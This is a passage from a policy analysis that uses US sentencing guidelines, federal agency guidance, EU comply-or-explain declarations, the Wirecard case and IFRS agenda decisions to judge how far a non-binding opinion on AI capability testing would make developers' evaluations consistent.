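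It therefore seems sensible for an opinion on AI testing to use pairs of cases that differ in one fact and to name that fact. Two cases could describe the same novices, tasks and baseline, but in one the model improves the novices' plans by a fifth of the rating scale and in the other by a twentieth. The issuing body could also test a draft on two groups of evaluators, show the examples to only one group, and compare the groups' verdicts on cases that look different from the examples.

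If affirmative examples sway evaluators as they do in accounting, the way an opinion frames its question will also affect their verdicts. An opinion about when a model crosses a threshold would push borderline verdicts toward caution, while one about when a developer may skip extra safeguards would push them toward leniency.

### Precise rules and broad principles

In two experiments with chief financial officers, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, found that CFOs applying a less precise standard agreed with each other more than those applying a more precise one. They were also less likely to report aggressively, which means choosing the accounting treatment that flatters the company. A strong audit committee, the part of the board that oversees financial reporting, reduced aggressive reporting under the more precise standard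 but made no difference under the less precise one.

One plausible reason is that a precise line shows people exactly how far they can go. For decades, US accounting rules treated a lease like a purchase if it lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life, so a company that wanted to avoid this could sign a lease for 74%. Some managers will do this and others won't, so similar transactions are accounted for differently.

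This is a problem for the idea that a fixed numerical rule would close much of the gap between AI developers' verdicts. Under Gupta and colleagues' 10% mark for expert-level conversations, for example, a developer whose model scored 11% could change the sample of conversations or the prompts and test again. A rule that fixed the cut-off but not the sampling would leave developers several ways to stay under it. A vague standard isn't automatically better, though. CFOs share professional training and a long history of similar cases, which may be why a loose principle was enough for them, and AI evaluators have much less of either.

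### Money, lawyers and time

The sums in these games were small. McAdams and Nadler's players earned $7 on average on top of a $10 fee, and the best outcome in a round of Kuang and colleagues' game paid each player $3. A developer deciding whether to delay a release has far more to lose. Larger stakes wouldn't necessarily weaken advice if all the payoffs grew together. But in the Istanbul experiment, raising only the larger payoff, from 7 to 13, reduced obedience among the unfavored players from 58% to 41%.

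The players in the games also had no lawyers. Lawyers can find a convenient reading of an opinion, and they worry about how a decision will look in court. Sennetti, Becker and Lawrence (2011), in *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?*, found that jurors judged auditors more harshly if the auditors had relied on a principles-based standard. Auditors may therefore want precise rules to protect themselves, even if looser rules would make companies' accounts more consistent.

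Most sessions lasted an hour or less, and the source of the advice had no record before the session and no role after it. Real implementers deal with the same body for years and learn whether following its advice turns out well. Even in the Istanbul experiment, players were up to about 30 percentage points more likely to follow an unfavorable recommendation if following had been a good choice in the previous round. One bad opinion could make people less likely to follow the body's next one, and none of these experiments let an adviser correct a mistake.

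The biggest gap is that no experiment here gave participants both a standard to interpret and a reason to match each other. Players in the games had only the reason to match, and the accounting participants had only the standard. AI developers who received an opinion would have to interpret it and match each other at the same time, as US federal judges have had to do with the sentencing guidelines in real cases over decades.

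## What happened when US sentencing guidelines became advisory

In 1987 the US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, issued guidelines that federal judges had to follow when sentencing criminals. In January 2005, in United States v. Booker, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. The guidelines' text, the commission and the judges were the same just before and after the ruling, so the change is the closest thing to a direct test of what binding force adds.

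Congress wanted guidelines because judges disagreed so much about sentences. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, cites a 1974 study in which judges read identical reports on the same defendant, and one chose three years in prison while another chose twenty. The Supreme Court objected to binding guidelines because they made sentences depend on facts that no jury had decided. It kept the guidelines as advice instead of throwing them out.

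### Calculating a sentence

A judge gives the crime one of 43 offense levels and puts the defendant in one of six criminal history categories. Trespass starts at level 4 and kidnapping at level 32. Details such as the use of a gun raise the level, and accepting responsibility lowers it. A table converts the level and category into a range of months, and the top of the range exceeds the bottom by six months or 25%, whichever is more.

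*United States v. Whigham* (Gertner, 2010) sets out the guideline calculation for a street dealer sentenced in federal court in Boston. Whigham had sold 10.24 grams of crack cocaine, which gave an offense level of 24. Dealing near public housing added two levels and accepting responsibility took off three, leaving 23. Because his criminal record put him in the highest category, the range was 92 to 115 months. A rule for repeat offenders then raised the level to 31 and the range to 188 to 235 months. Even the prosecution asked for only 114 months, and Judge Gertner imposed 60.

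Since Booker, appeal courts have still required judges to calculate the range first. Judges must then weigh it with other factors Congress has listed, including the need to avoid unjustified differences between similar defendants, and give reasons. They must follow this procedure, but they need not choose a sentence within the range. In 2007 the Supreme Court made it easier to depart from the range. Appeal courts may presume that a sentence inside the range is reasonable, but they may not presume that one outside it is unreasonable. Judges may also depart because they disagree with the Commission's policy.

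Police had arrested Whigham in a sweep with other dealers, three of whom had the same guideline range. Gertner gave one of them 53 months, and other judges gave the remaining two 84 and 120. The men's histories differed, so the gaps between their sentences don't prove that the judges were inconsistent. But four men with the same range received sentences between 53 and 120 months, none inside that range.

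### Comparing judges in the same courthouse

Most federal courthouses assign cases to judges by some form of random draw. Over hundreds of cases, each judge should see about the same mix of crimes and defendants, so if one judge's sentences are much longer than a colleague's, the judge is the likely reason.

The legal scholar Ryan Scott used this method in 2010 to study 2,262 sentences by ten judges in Boston. Many cases carry a mandatory minimum, a floor set by Congress that Booker left binding. In the other cases, according to Yang, the judge's identity explained 1.4% of the variation in sentence length before Booker and 8% after the 2007 rulings. Lenient and harsh judges ended up more than two years apart on average. Some judges kept going below the guideline range about 16% of the time, while others increased their rate to as much as 53%. The model of compliance would predict this split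 if departing from advice suits some implementers more than others.

Ten judges are a small sample, and several of Scott's statistical models didn't produce significant results. Yang found that disagreement also increased more in Boston than in the average courthouse.

Yang linked 636,063 sentences from 2000 to 2009 to the judges who imposed them. To check that cases were assigned to judges at random, Yang tested whether some judges saw unusually many defendants of a particular sex, age, race, family size or education. Yang dropped the courthouses that failed this test, which left 270,334 cases in 163 courthouses. Yang then estimated how many extra months a defendant would get from a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average, a level that roughly one judge in six meets or exceeds.

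| Period | Guidelines | Extra months, all cases | Extra months, no mandatory minimum | Spread in rates of going below the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000 – Apr 2003 | Binding | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 – Jan 2005 | Binding, with stricter appeals | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 points |
| Jan 2005 – Nov 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 points |
| Dec 2007 – Sep 2009 | Advisory, with looser appeals | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 points |

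The last column is the standard deviation of judges' rates, and it leaves out reductions that prosecutors requested in return for a defendant's help.

Yang found that differences between judges doubled, from 2.6 to 5.3 months, but about half of the increase came before Booker, while the guidelines were still binding. The increase at Booker itself, from 4.0 to 4.7 months, is small enough to be chance. Among cases without a mandatory minimum, judges differed about as much after the 2007 rulings as they had just before Booker.

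The last column is better evidence that Booker mattered. The spread had been shrinking, but it nearly doubled when the guidelines became advisory and widened again after the 2007 rulings. The overall share of sentences below the range also jumped right after Booker, although by 2009 it had only returned to its level before Congress tightened appeals in 2003. Perhaps many of the new departures were small, so judges disagreed much more about whether to leave the range than about how long people should spend in prison.

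### How much consistency survived

A fair comparison also needs a period without guidelines. Yang reports an earlier study of 25 cities, which found that the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17% in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93, after the guidelines took effect. *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) found a similar decline in the share of variation due to the judge, from 2.32% to 1.24%.

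Yang's figures can be put on roughly the same scale. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, two judges picked at random differ on average by 1.13 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 5.3 months means an average difference of about 6.0 months. *Free at Last* (Yang, 2015) equates two months with 4% of the average sentence, which implies an average of about 50 months. The difference between judges was therefore about 12% of the average sentence after the 2007 rulings, compared with about 6% in 2000–03.

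| Period | Guidelines | Approximate difference between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | None | 17% |
| 1988–93 | Binding | 11% |
| 2000–03 | Binding | 6% |
| 2007–09 | Advisory | 12% |

The studies covered different courts and used different methods, so their results can be compared only roughly. The comparison suggests that judges were about as consistent under advisory guidelines as in the first years of binding ones, and more consistent than with no guidelines, but that the gains in consistency from the later binding years were lost.

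Even these numbers may not capture all the differences between judges. Yang compares defendants with the same offense level, but a judge has to find some of the facts that determine that level. If two judges reached different levels for the same conduct, this method would miss the difference.

TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University, found in *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices* that a few very long sentences distort averages, so it compared judges' median sentences instead. It found significant differences between judges in 95 of 154 courthouses between 2007 and 2011. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* repeated the comparison for 2016 to 2020 and found that consistency varied widely between courthouses. The judges' medians were identical in seven of 159 courthouses, within six months of each other in another thirty, and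 more than five years apart in five.

### The Commission's own figures

The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) compared judges within each of 30 cities by the average percentage difference between their sentences and the bottom of the guideline range. The gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judges averaged 18.2 percentage points in the first years after Booker, 23.7 after the 2007 rulings and 27.6 from 2011 to 2017. The gap grew in 25 of the 30 cities between the first period and the last.

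All three periods came after Booker, so these figures can't show what the ruling did. They show that agreement kept falling for more than a decade, though more slowly after 2011. A review of the advisory system after its first two years would have been too optimistic, and an early review of an opinion on AI testing could be too.

Judges can also agree with one another without following the guidelines. Law360 reported that in Oklahoma City, differences between judges shrank after Booker while the average sentence got shorter.

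The guidelines have kept a lot of their influence. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's newest data, 51.5% of sentences in fiscal year 2025 were inside the range, the highest share in ten years, up from a low of 41.9% in 2022. These shares measure how often judges follow the guidelines, not whether judges agree with each other. The national figure would be the same if every judge followed the range half the time, or if half the judges always followed it and the rest never did.

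Until November 2025, judges calculated the guideline range, considered the manual's own grounds for departing from it, and then considered the wider factors in the statute. That month, the Commission removed the second step. According to National Law Review, courts had relied on the wider factors in 32% of sentencings in fiscal year 2024 and on departures in only 4%. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) still describes the guidelines as the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence.

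### Other explanations

Prosecutors are the most serious complication, because they can add a charge with a mandatory minimum after they learn which judge has the case. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, concluded that they appear to choose these charges partly according to the judge. Some of the apparent disagreement between judges may therefore be prosecutors reacting to judges. Leaving out cases with mandatory minimums cuts the measured differences by up to half, but if prosecutors add charges selectively, the remaining cases are no longer a random draw.

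Yang calculates that the chance of an appeals court reversing a judge on sentencing matters fell from 36% in 2006 to 26% in 2008. Judges' rates of sentencing below the guideline range converged when Congress made appellate review stricter in 2003, and spread further apart when the Supreme Court loosened it in 2007. Neither change altered whether the guidelines were binding. This suggests that the strength of the binding review behind a text matters, as well as whether the text itself is binding.

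Random assignment of cases makes judges within a courthouse comparable, but it can't rule out a change in the kinds of cases that courts hear. If courts receive more cases of a type on which judges disagree, differences between judges' sentences grow even if no judge changes how they sentence. The caseload may also explain part of the recent recovery in sentences within the guideline range. Immigration offenses made up 35.7% of cases in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2025, according to The Federal Docket's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Releases 3rd Quarter Data* (2025).

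Habit probably helped the guidelines survive, since most judges in the years after Booker had spent their careers on the bench applying binding guidelines. Yang found that judges appointed after the ruling were 4.6 percentage points more likely than colleagues in the same courthouse to sentence below the range without a prosecutor's request, and 2.4 points more likely to sentence above it. But habit doesn't seem to be the main reason judges followed the guidelines. If it were, compliance should have collapsed as the older judges left, yet about half of sentences are still inside the range twenty years later.

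Judges may also have been careful because they feared losing their new freedom. The attorney general called for a "fix" within months of Booker. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of judges preferred the advisory system and only 3% the old binding one. Congress never rebuilt the system, as *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* recounts, but judges couldn't have known that in 2005.

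### Reasoned disagreement

Gertner replied to Scott in the Whigham ruling, arguing that differences between Boston judges came from reasoned objections to flawed guidelines, and that appeal courts or the Commission would settle them in time. Two people with the same score can deserve very different punishments, so judges who all followed the range could be consistent and still unjust.

The point about justice seems right to me, but the prediction has held up less well. Differences were still growing in most of the Commission's cities in the period that ended in 2017. They also partly followed political lines. After the 2007 rulings, the gap between Democratic and Republican appointees in how often they went below the range on their own initiative grew by 2.7 points. The two groups may sincerely disagree about punishment rather than be acting in bad faith, but publishing reasons doesn't by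 itself make judges' views converge.

### States with voluntary guidelines

Some states' guidelines were voluntary at first, so habits from a binding period can't explain their early effect. Alabama, for example, had no guidelines until it introduced voluntary ones in 2006, according to *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*.

Pfaff (2006), in *The Continued Vitality of Structured Sentencing following Blakely*, concluded that voluntary guidelines for state judges are a workable but somewhat less effective alternative to presumptive guidelines, which judges must follow unless they can justify departing. Voluntary guidelines also appeared to reduce the role of race and sex in sentencing. This fits the federal evidence that advisory guidelines work better than none but less well than mandatory ones. However, states choose their own systems, and those that choose voluntary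 guidelines may have judges who were already more willing to follow advice.

### Judges and AI developers

Like judges, AI evaluators are trained professionals who can publish their reasons. An advisory opinion could give them a numerical starting point, such as the size of improvement in a novice's plans that normally counts as significant. Each developer would report its result against that number before arguing for a different verdict. Federal judges must calculate the guideline range before choosing a sentence, but a developer that disliked the default could leave it out of its report.

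Judges and AI developers also have very different incentives. A judge earns nothing extra from a short sentence, while a developer that concludes its model is safe can release it sooner. A judge who departs from the range risks a reversal, which means more work and may hurt the chance of promotion, whereas no appeals court reviews a developer's verdict. Judges' sentences still became less consistent under these fairly favorable conditions, so developers' evaluations would probably vary even more with only an advisory opinion to guide them.

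Inconsistency among AI evaluators would be harder to detect than inconsistency among judges. Federal courts sentenced 61,678 people under the guidelines in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, and researchers needed hundreds of thousands of cases to measure how judges differed. AI developers release far fewer models, and each developer mostly evaluates its own. To learn whether evaluators agree, a central body would have to give several of them the same model.

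The result of a compulsory calculation still depends on its inputs. Whigham's offense level rose with the quantity of drugs, and Gertner pointed out that the quantity depended largely on how many times undercover buyers had approached the dealer. Scores on dangerous-capability evaluations similarly depend on elicitation.

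## Interviews and declarations: what those who receive guidance say they do

Courts record every sentence they impose, so researchers could measure how closely federal judges followed their guidelines. Most people and companies that receive non-binding guidance leave no such record. Much of the evidence about them comes from what they say in interviews or official declarations, and they sometimes have reasons not to be fully truthful.

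### Why American companies follow guidance they could ignore

US federal agencies publish far more guidance than regulations. Guidance explains how an agency reads the law or plans to use its discretion, and it is not supposed to bind anyone. Critics have complained for decades that in practice it does. Parrillo examined this complaint in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) by interviewing 135 people in 2016 and 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. About a quarter were agency officials, 48% worked in industry and 19% worked for campaign groups or unions. The interviewees covered eight fields of regulation, though nearly half were experts on either the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

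Companies often felt overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, especially if they needed the agency's approval. A former senior FDA official gave two rules for getting a drug approved: find out what the agency wants, then "do it and don't argue". A company that asks to design a study differently often hears that it can, but that this will be "a review issue", meaning the company will learn whether the study is acceptable only after it has paid for it. Studies can cost $100 million.

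Companies follow EPA guidance more closely when they need the agency's approval. Pesticide makers closely follow its guidance on safety studies until it registers their product. Most registrations are permanent, so afterwards, an EPA official said, a company can tell the agency "thanks, we're not interested". Compliance also depends on how much a delay would hurt the company. Carmakers do what the EPA says because they can't ship a new model until it certifies the emissions, and a year's wait could put them behind a competitor. Paper mills argue with the EPA more freely because their old permits remain valid while they wait for new ones.

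Banks follow guidance mainly to stay on good terms with their examiners. Banking rules are so complicated that every bank breaks some of them, and each wants its examiner to treat the violations as honest mistakes. One former Federal Reserve official advises banks never to reply that something "was only guidance". Another interviewee recalled an examiner who criticized a bank by citing an article the examiner had written for the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank decided not to contest the criticism.

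Companies also employ more compliance officers than they used to, who have career reasons to keep regulators happy. Parrillo attributes the increase partly to the US Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines for organizations encouraged companies to hire them. The last source of pressure is the threat of enforcement, which depends on the chance of getting caught, the likely penalty and the cost of an investigation, which even a company that wins has to bear.

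Where these pressures are weak, guidance has less influence. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has so few inspectors that people often say it could visit each employer only once every seventy years. Interviewees said most employers were less likely to follow its guidance. According to a lawyer who deals with both agencies, the EPA's pesticide office has even less enforcement capacity for its size, but companies work closely with it because they need its approval.

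AI developers in most places can release a model without government approval, so an opinion on testing would have roughly the standing of OSHA's guidance. Wanting good relations with officials might give developers some reason to follow it, but probably not enough. A former consumer finance consultant told Parrillo that a business line worth $10 million or $20 million would not justify antagonizing a bank's regulator, while one worth $100 million might. A leading AI model is worth far more than $100 million to its developer.

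Parrillo did not count how often companies followed guidance, so the interviews can't give a compliance rate. They may also overstate the pressure to comply. Industry lawyers have an interest in describing guidance as coercive, and Parrillo found interviewees by asking well-connected people for names, then asking the people they named for more. Of the 100 interviewees outside government, 58 were former officials. But staff at Public Citizen, a watchdog that often wants the FDA to be tougher, agreed that the agency has the most leverage before approval. The pesticide case is hard to explain as lobbying, since the same companies deal with the same office and become less cooperative once they have what they need.

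These interviews and declarations are mostly evidence of agreement on method. Drug companies run the studies that FDA guidance describes, but the FDA decides whether the results are good enough, so the verdicts are as consistent as one agency can make them. AI developers, by contrast, reach their own verdicts.

### Why officials refuse exceptions

Agencies are supposed to consider requests to depart from guidance, and Parrillo found that they often resist. An exception for one company brings protests from its competitors and accusations of favoritism from journalists, campaigners and members of Congress. Other companies then ask for the same treatment. Officials have to investigate each request and often need a senior colleague's approval, which takes time they may not have. Companies may be afraid to appeal to the superiors of an official they will have to deal with again.

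Sometimes officials refuse alternatives to the guidance simply because they are convinced it is right. Parrillo considers this the most problematic reason, because an agency that wants to rule out alternatives should make a binding rule, which requires public consultation.

Parrillo's preferred solution is "principled flexibility", in which an agency publishes its reasons whenever it allows a departure from its guidance, and the exception then applies to similar cases. A body advising AI developers could do the same. If it accepted one developer's reasons for using test participants with more training than the opinion recommends, others could use the same exception, and outsiders would know why the tests differed. This would take a lot of resources for a small body that had to understand each developer's tests.

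### Declaring compliance in the European Union

The European Union asks regulators to say publicly whether they follow guidance. Its financial supervisory authorities, including the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the European Banking Authority (EBA), issue guidelines to national regulators, who must "make every effort to comply". Under this comply-or-explain system, each regulator must state within two months whether it complies, intends to comply or does not, and give reasons if it does not. ESMA decides case by case whether to publish those reasons.

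ESMA has guidelines on how national regulators check listed companies' accounts, which includes deciding what to do about companies that ignore agenda decisions. In its *Guidelines Compliance Table* (April 2025), 26 of 30 countries declared that they complied. Greece said it intended to, and Austria, Bulgaria and the Netherlands said they did not. Bulgaria lacked money and staff, the Dutch regulator needed a judge's involvement to use some of the powers the guidelines call for, and Austria's regulator couldn't properly supervise the private panel that does part of the work.

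Authorities have been slower to comply with newer guidelines on sustainability reporting. The corresponding *Guidelines Compliance Table* (2025), dated November, lists 31 authorities, of which 15 complied, 11 intended to and five did not. Many were waiting for their parliaments to pass the underlying EU directive into national law. France said it would comply only once every other national authority had the legal basis to do so, which is a tipping point of 100% in the model of compliance. If every country took that position, a delay in one parliament could delay compliance everywhere.

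No regulator in either table said that it thought a guideline was wrong. That may be because the heads of the national regulators sit on the board that adopts the guidelines, so they can settle disagreements beforehand. Blaming a missing power is also less awkward than criticizing a colleague's text.

The labels are not consistent. Cyprus and one of Denmark's two authorities said they complied with all the sustainability guidelines except certain ones, but Cyprus is listed as "intends to comply" and the Danish authority as "no". Hungary is also listed as "intends to comply", although it had already used the guidelines to analyze companies' 2024 reports. Another *Guidelines Compliance Table* (2025), on investment funds and dated May, still lists Bulgaria as intending to comply by 30 June 2022, nearly three years earlier.

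ESMA accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of the entries, because the regulators supply them. A "yes" is easy to give and usually comes without details, so it shows at most that a regulator claims to use the recommended method. A "no" is more informative, since the regulator has to admit a shortcoming and explain it.

### Wirecard

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, had told ESMA that it could not follow Guideline 7, because it had no power to make companies correct their accounts, or Guideline 17, because German confidentiality rules kept BaFin's decisions out of the examples that ESMA publishes.

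On 22 June 2020 Wirecard, a payments company in Germany's leading share index, announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing. Three days later, the European Commission asked ESMA to investigate. ICAEW's *ESMA identifies German supervisory failings in Wirecard case* notes that ESMA has no direct supervisory powers over financial reporting. ESMA therefore assessed the German authorities against its own guidelines. Experts from ESMA and national regulators questioned the authorities, reviewed their work since 2015, and published the results that November in ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020).

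Germany divided the job between the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) and BaFin. FREP examined companies' accounts first. BaFin could ask FREP to examine a company, but could take over only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. The reviewers rated both bodies against seven guidelines. Where two ratings appear below, the first covers 2015 to 2018 and the second 2019 to 2020.

| Guideline | BaFin | FREP |
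|---|---|---|
| Staff and resources | Fully met | Fully met |
| Independence | Partially met | Fully met |
| Choosing companies to examine | Largely, then fully met | Partially, then fully met |
| Examination procedures | Not applicable, then largely met | Partially, then largely met |
| Judging what is material | Not applicable, then largely met | Partially, then largely met |
| Following up on decisions | Not applicable | Not applicable |
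| Raising new issues with ESMA | Fully met | Fully met |

"Partially met" meant severe deficiencies that left some material risks unaddressed. Germany had said it couldn't follow two of the guidelines, and neither of them received this rating.

The guidelines recommend choosing companies to examine through a mix of risk assessment, random sampling and rotation. FREP had such a system, and the reviewers agreed that FREP followed it. But FREP did not treat press allegations about Wirecard as a sign of risk, so it never chose to examine the company's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017. The reviewers accepted FREP's method but disagreed with its judgment about Wirecard.

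FREP examined the 2014 accounts and found no error. The reviewers thought it should have concentrated more on items important to Wirecard's business, such as money owed by customers, and been more skeptical of Wirecard when whistleblowers and journalists made allegations during the examination. BaFin later asked FREP to examine the 2018 accounts. Serious allegations about the business Wirecard ran through outside partners appeared in the press in early 2019, but the examination didn't cover that business until October.

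BaFin's low rating for independence had other causes. Some of its staff who monitored market abuse had traded Wirecard securities, and BaFin lacked information about its employees' shareholdings. It also sent the finance ministry frequent, detailed reports on the case, sometimes before it acted. The reviewers found no concrete evidence that the ministry had interfered. BaFin shared information less well internally, and the team responsible for company accounts missed relevant articles, including some that were followed by a sharp fall in Wirecard's share price.

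It is easy to see what a regulator should have noticed once a company has collapsed. The reviewers challenged one another about hindsight, but they chose the case because it had gone wrong, so it can't show how often a "yes" hides a problem. Sven Giegold, then a German member of the European Parliament, made a different complaint in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin* (Giegold, 2020), calling the framework for these reviews narrow.

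Peer review had not fixed some known problems before the scandal. A 2017 review recommended that FREP's president and vice-president stop sitting on companies' supervisory boards, and warned that confidentiality rules kept FREP and BaFin from sharing information. The 2020 reviewers had to repeat both points. Germany substantially revised its system after the scandal, according to ESMA's 2024 announcement, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024). Embarrassment over the €1.9 billion shortfall probably did more to bring about the revision than either review.

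By April 2025 the compliance table listed Germany as an unqualified "yes". Less than nine months earlier, ESMA still wanted BaFin to be more independent of the government and stricter about staff share trading, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke*. Germany may have dealt with both points by April, but the table doesn't show whether it did.

A peer review on a different subject may have had better results. ESMA (2026) reported that its 2022 review of how six regulators, including BaFin, supervised cross-border investment firms had "successfully driven improvements". ESMA was judging its own work, however. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes follow-up report to the peer review on the supervision* (2026) also notes that the follow-up covered areas where regulators had fallen short, so it would have missed any other area that had got worse since 2022.

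AI developers could declare their compliance in the same way, and the gaps they admitted would be worth knowing about. But a developer could follow a written elicitation procedure and honestly declare compliance even though its testers gave up too early on a model that could do more. Reviewing a few randomly chosen evaluations would be more informative than waiting for an accident, because it would show how often a "yes" is justified.

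### When courts must consider a non-binding text

A regulator's declaration can affect companies too. In 2016 the EBA issued guidelines on how banks design and sell products to consumers. The following year the French banking regulator, ACPR, declared in a notice that it complied with them and that they applied to the institutions it supervised. The French Banking Federation asked a French court to annul the notice, arguing that the EBA had exceeded its powers.

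The French court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021) that the EBA had only "a power to exhort and to persuade". Regulators could depart from its guidelines if they gave reasons. Because the guidelines were not binding, nobody could sue directly to annul them, a rule that Meta later faced when it challenged an opinion of the European Data Protection Board. But a national court could ask the EU court whether guidelines were valid. The judges upheld the EBA's guidelines, although their adviser, the Advocate General, had recommended declaring them invalid.

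They also repeated the rule from *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), in which a Belgian labor tribunal asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about the effect of European recommendations on occupational diseases. The court answered that recommendations can't give people rights they can rely on in court, but that national judges must take them into consideration, especially when a recommendation clarifies national law that implements it or when it supplements binding EU rules.

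The rule encourages judges in every member state to agree on meaning, because they all have to consider the same text. They don't have to accept its interpretation, and they can still apply it differently to similar cases. American judges have a similar but more precise duty to calculate the guideline range before they depart from it.

The French lawsuit is better evidence of the guidelines' influence than any compliance table, because companies rarely spend years fighting advice they feel free to ignore. The banks spent nearly four years fighting a notice about guidelines that were not binding, and Quelhas's *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review* describes a second challenge they brought afterwards.

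ESMA sometimes describes its own guidelines as if they were binding. Three years after the French case, its *Follow-up Report to the fast-track peer review* (2024) stated that checks on company accounts have "to be carried out in accordance with" the guidelines.

An opinion on AI testing could have a similar indirect effect if it explained a binding law. If it only interpreted a developer's own safety framework, the Grimaldi rule would give judges no reason to consult it. They might still consult it if someone sued the developer for breaking its promises.

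## The record of the international accounting interpretations committee

Accountants have sent questions about their rules to a central committee for more than two decades. Their record is a closer comparison for AI developers than the record of federal judges, because a company's reported profit can depend on how an accounting standard is interpreted.

Many countries require listed companies to follow the IFRS Accounting Standards. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body, writes the standards but can't punish companies that break them. The standards mostly state principles, so two companies can in good faith account for the same transaction differently. Since 2002, the IFRS Interpretations Committee has answered questions about how to apply the standards.

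### How a question becomes an agenda decision

Anyone can send the committee a question, and its staff then find out how common the problem is and how companies deal with it. When someone asked about cloud computing, for example, the staff wrote to national standard setters, securities regulators and large accounting firms, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Cloud computing arrangements*. The Foundation is the parent organization of the board and the committee.

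Under the IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026), a question must pass four tests before the committee will consider changing the standards:

- The transaction is common, and companies account for it differently enough to matter.
- The existing standards don't give companies an adequate basis for working out the answer.
- The committee can settle the matter within the existing standards and the concepts behind them.
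- The question is narrow enough to handle efficiently, but not so narrow that an amendment isn't worth the trouble.

If a question passes all four, the committee either writes a formal interpretation, which becomes part of the standards, or recommends that the board amend a standard. Otherwise it publishes an agenda decision explaining why no change is needed. In March 2026, for example, it turned down one question because the matter did not have widespread effect (IFRS Interpretations Committee, *IFRIC Update March 2026*, 2026). When the committee turns down a question because the standards already contain the answer, it typically explains that answer, and this explanation is the advisory opinion.

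The committee first publishes a draft agenda decision and normally gives the public 60 days to comment. It can then confirm the draft, revise it or reconsider changing the standards. The board can object before publication, and four objections stop it. A formal interpretation needs a supermajority of the board, so an agenda decision is much easier to approve. The IFRS Foundation's *Compilation of Agenda Decisions Volume 14 published* (2026) lists eight new decisions and six updated ones for the six months to April 2026.

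### From rejection notice to requirement

The committee's procedures used to call agenda decisions "rejection notices", and for years it was unclear whether companies had to follow them. In 2013 the Foundation's handbook described their explanations as "helpful, informative and persuasive" but without the authority of the standards.

*Interpreting IFRS*, by Ramassa and Quagli, describes a failed attempt to make it easier for companies to follow agenda decisions. A company that voluntarily changes an accounting policy normally has to rework its earlier figures too, unless that is impracticable. In 2017 the board proposed relaxing this requirement for companies that changed a policy because of an agenda decision. The board dropped the proposal after it revived the argument about the status of these decisions.

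The Foundation settled the matter in August 2020, when it revised its handbook to state that the explanations derive their authority from the standards themselves. David Hardidge, a reporting expert, told INTHEBLACK, the magazine of the professional body CPA Australia, that a company has to comply with the standards, so "by implication" it has to follow the committee's account of what they already require. The revision also gave the board its power to object. Hardidge welcomed that because some earlier decisions had been borderline and had passed by a single vote.

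Companies also became entitled to "sufficient time" to make a change. Agenda decisions have no effective date, and what counts as sufficient is a matter of judgment. According to the accounting firm KPMG, Sue Lloyd, who chaired the committee, wrote that the board had in mind "a matter of months rather than years".

The committee still can't compel anyone, but since 2020 a company that ignores a relevant decision can't properly claim that its accounts comply with the standards. The years before 2020 are therefore better evidence about advisory opinions. The Foundation's argument also works only for a body that interprets a binding text. If an AI developer wrote its safety framework voluntarily, an opinion on what the framework means has no more authority than the framework.

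### What the committee published from 2002 to 2019

Ramassa and Quagli collected all 325 agenda decisions from these 18 years. They set aside 43 that passed the question to the board and four that led to minor fixes, which left 278 final answers. Over the same period the committee completed only 23 formal interpretations, three of them after 2012.

They then sorted the answers by how much help each gave. Full guidance resolved the question, for example by ruling that a company can't treat a particular cost as an asset. Partial guidance gave some help but left the outcome to the company's judgment.

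| | 2002–06 | 2007–12 | 2013–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 88 | 76 | 114 |
| No guidance | 52.3% | 40.8% | 14.9% |
| Partial guidance | 4.5% | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Full guidance | 43.2% | 46.0% | 77.2% |
| Average length in words | 157 | 257 | 471 |
| Share of answers with guidance that called the standard "clear" | 50% | 2% | 1% |

In 2019 all 23 answers included guidance. The two researchers designed the categories together, but only one person did the sorting, so there is no way to calculate how often two readers would have agreed. The line between partial and full guidance is probably the least reliable part of the sorting. The fall in answers with no guidance is too large for sorting errors to explain.

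The last row has a practical explanation. If the committee calls a standard clear, a company that had read it differently seems to have made an error, whereas a company that learns something new from the committee can simply change its policy. A 2012 staff paper called correcting an error "the Scarlet Letter of financial reporting", because readers then doubt the managers' competence or honesty and may consider suing. By avoiding the word "error", the committee made it easier for companies to follow its answers without admitting a mistake. A body advising AI developers would be wise to do the same, because a developer has less reason to resist a better test if it can adopt the test without admitting that its earlier safety reports were wrong.

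Ramassa and Quagli think the committee gave more help to win acceptance after years of criticism that it was unhelpful. They concede that the board had also finished several large projects, that the comment period was longer, and that companies may have learned to ask better questions. They also treat length as a sign of clarity, although they recommend dividing the longer texts into sections to make them easier to read.

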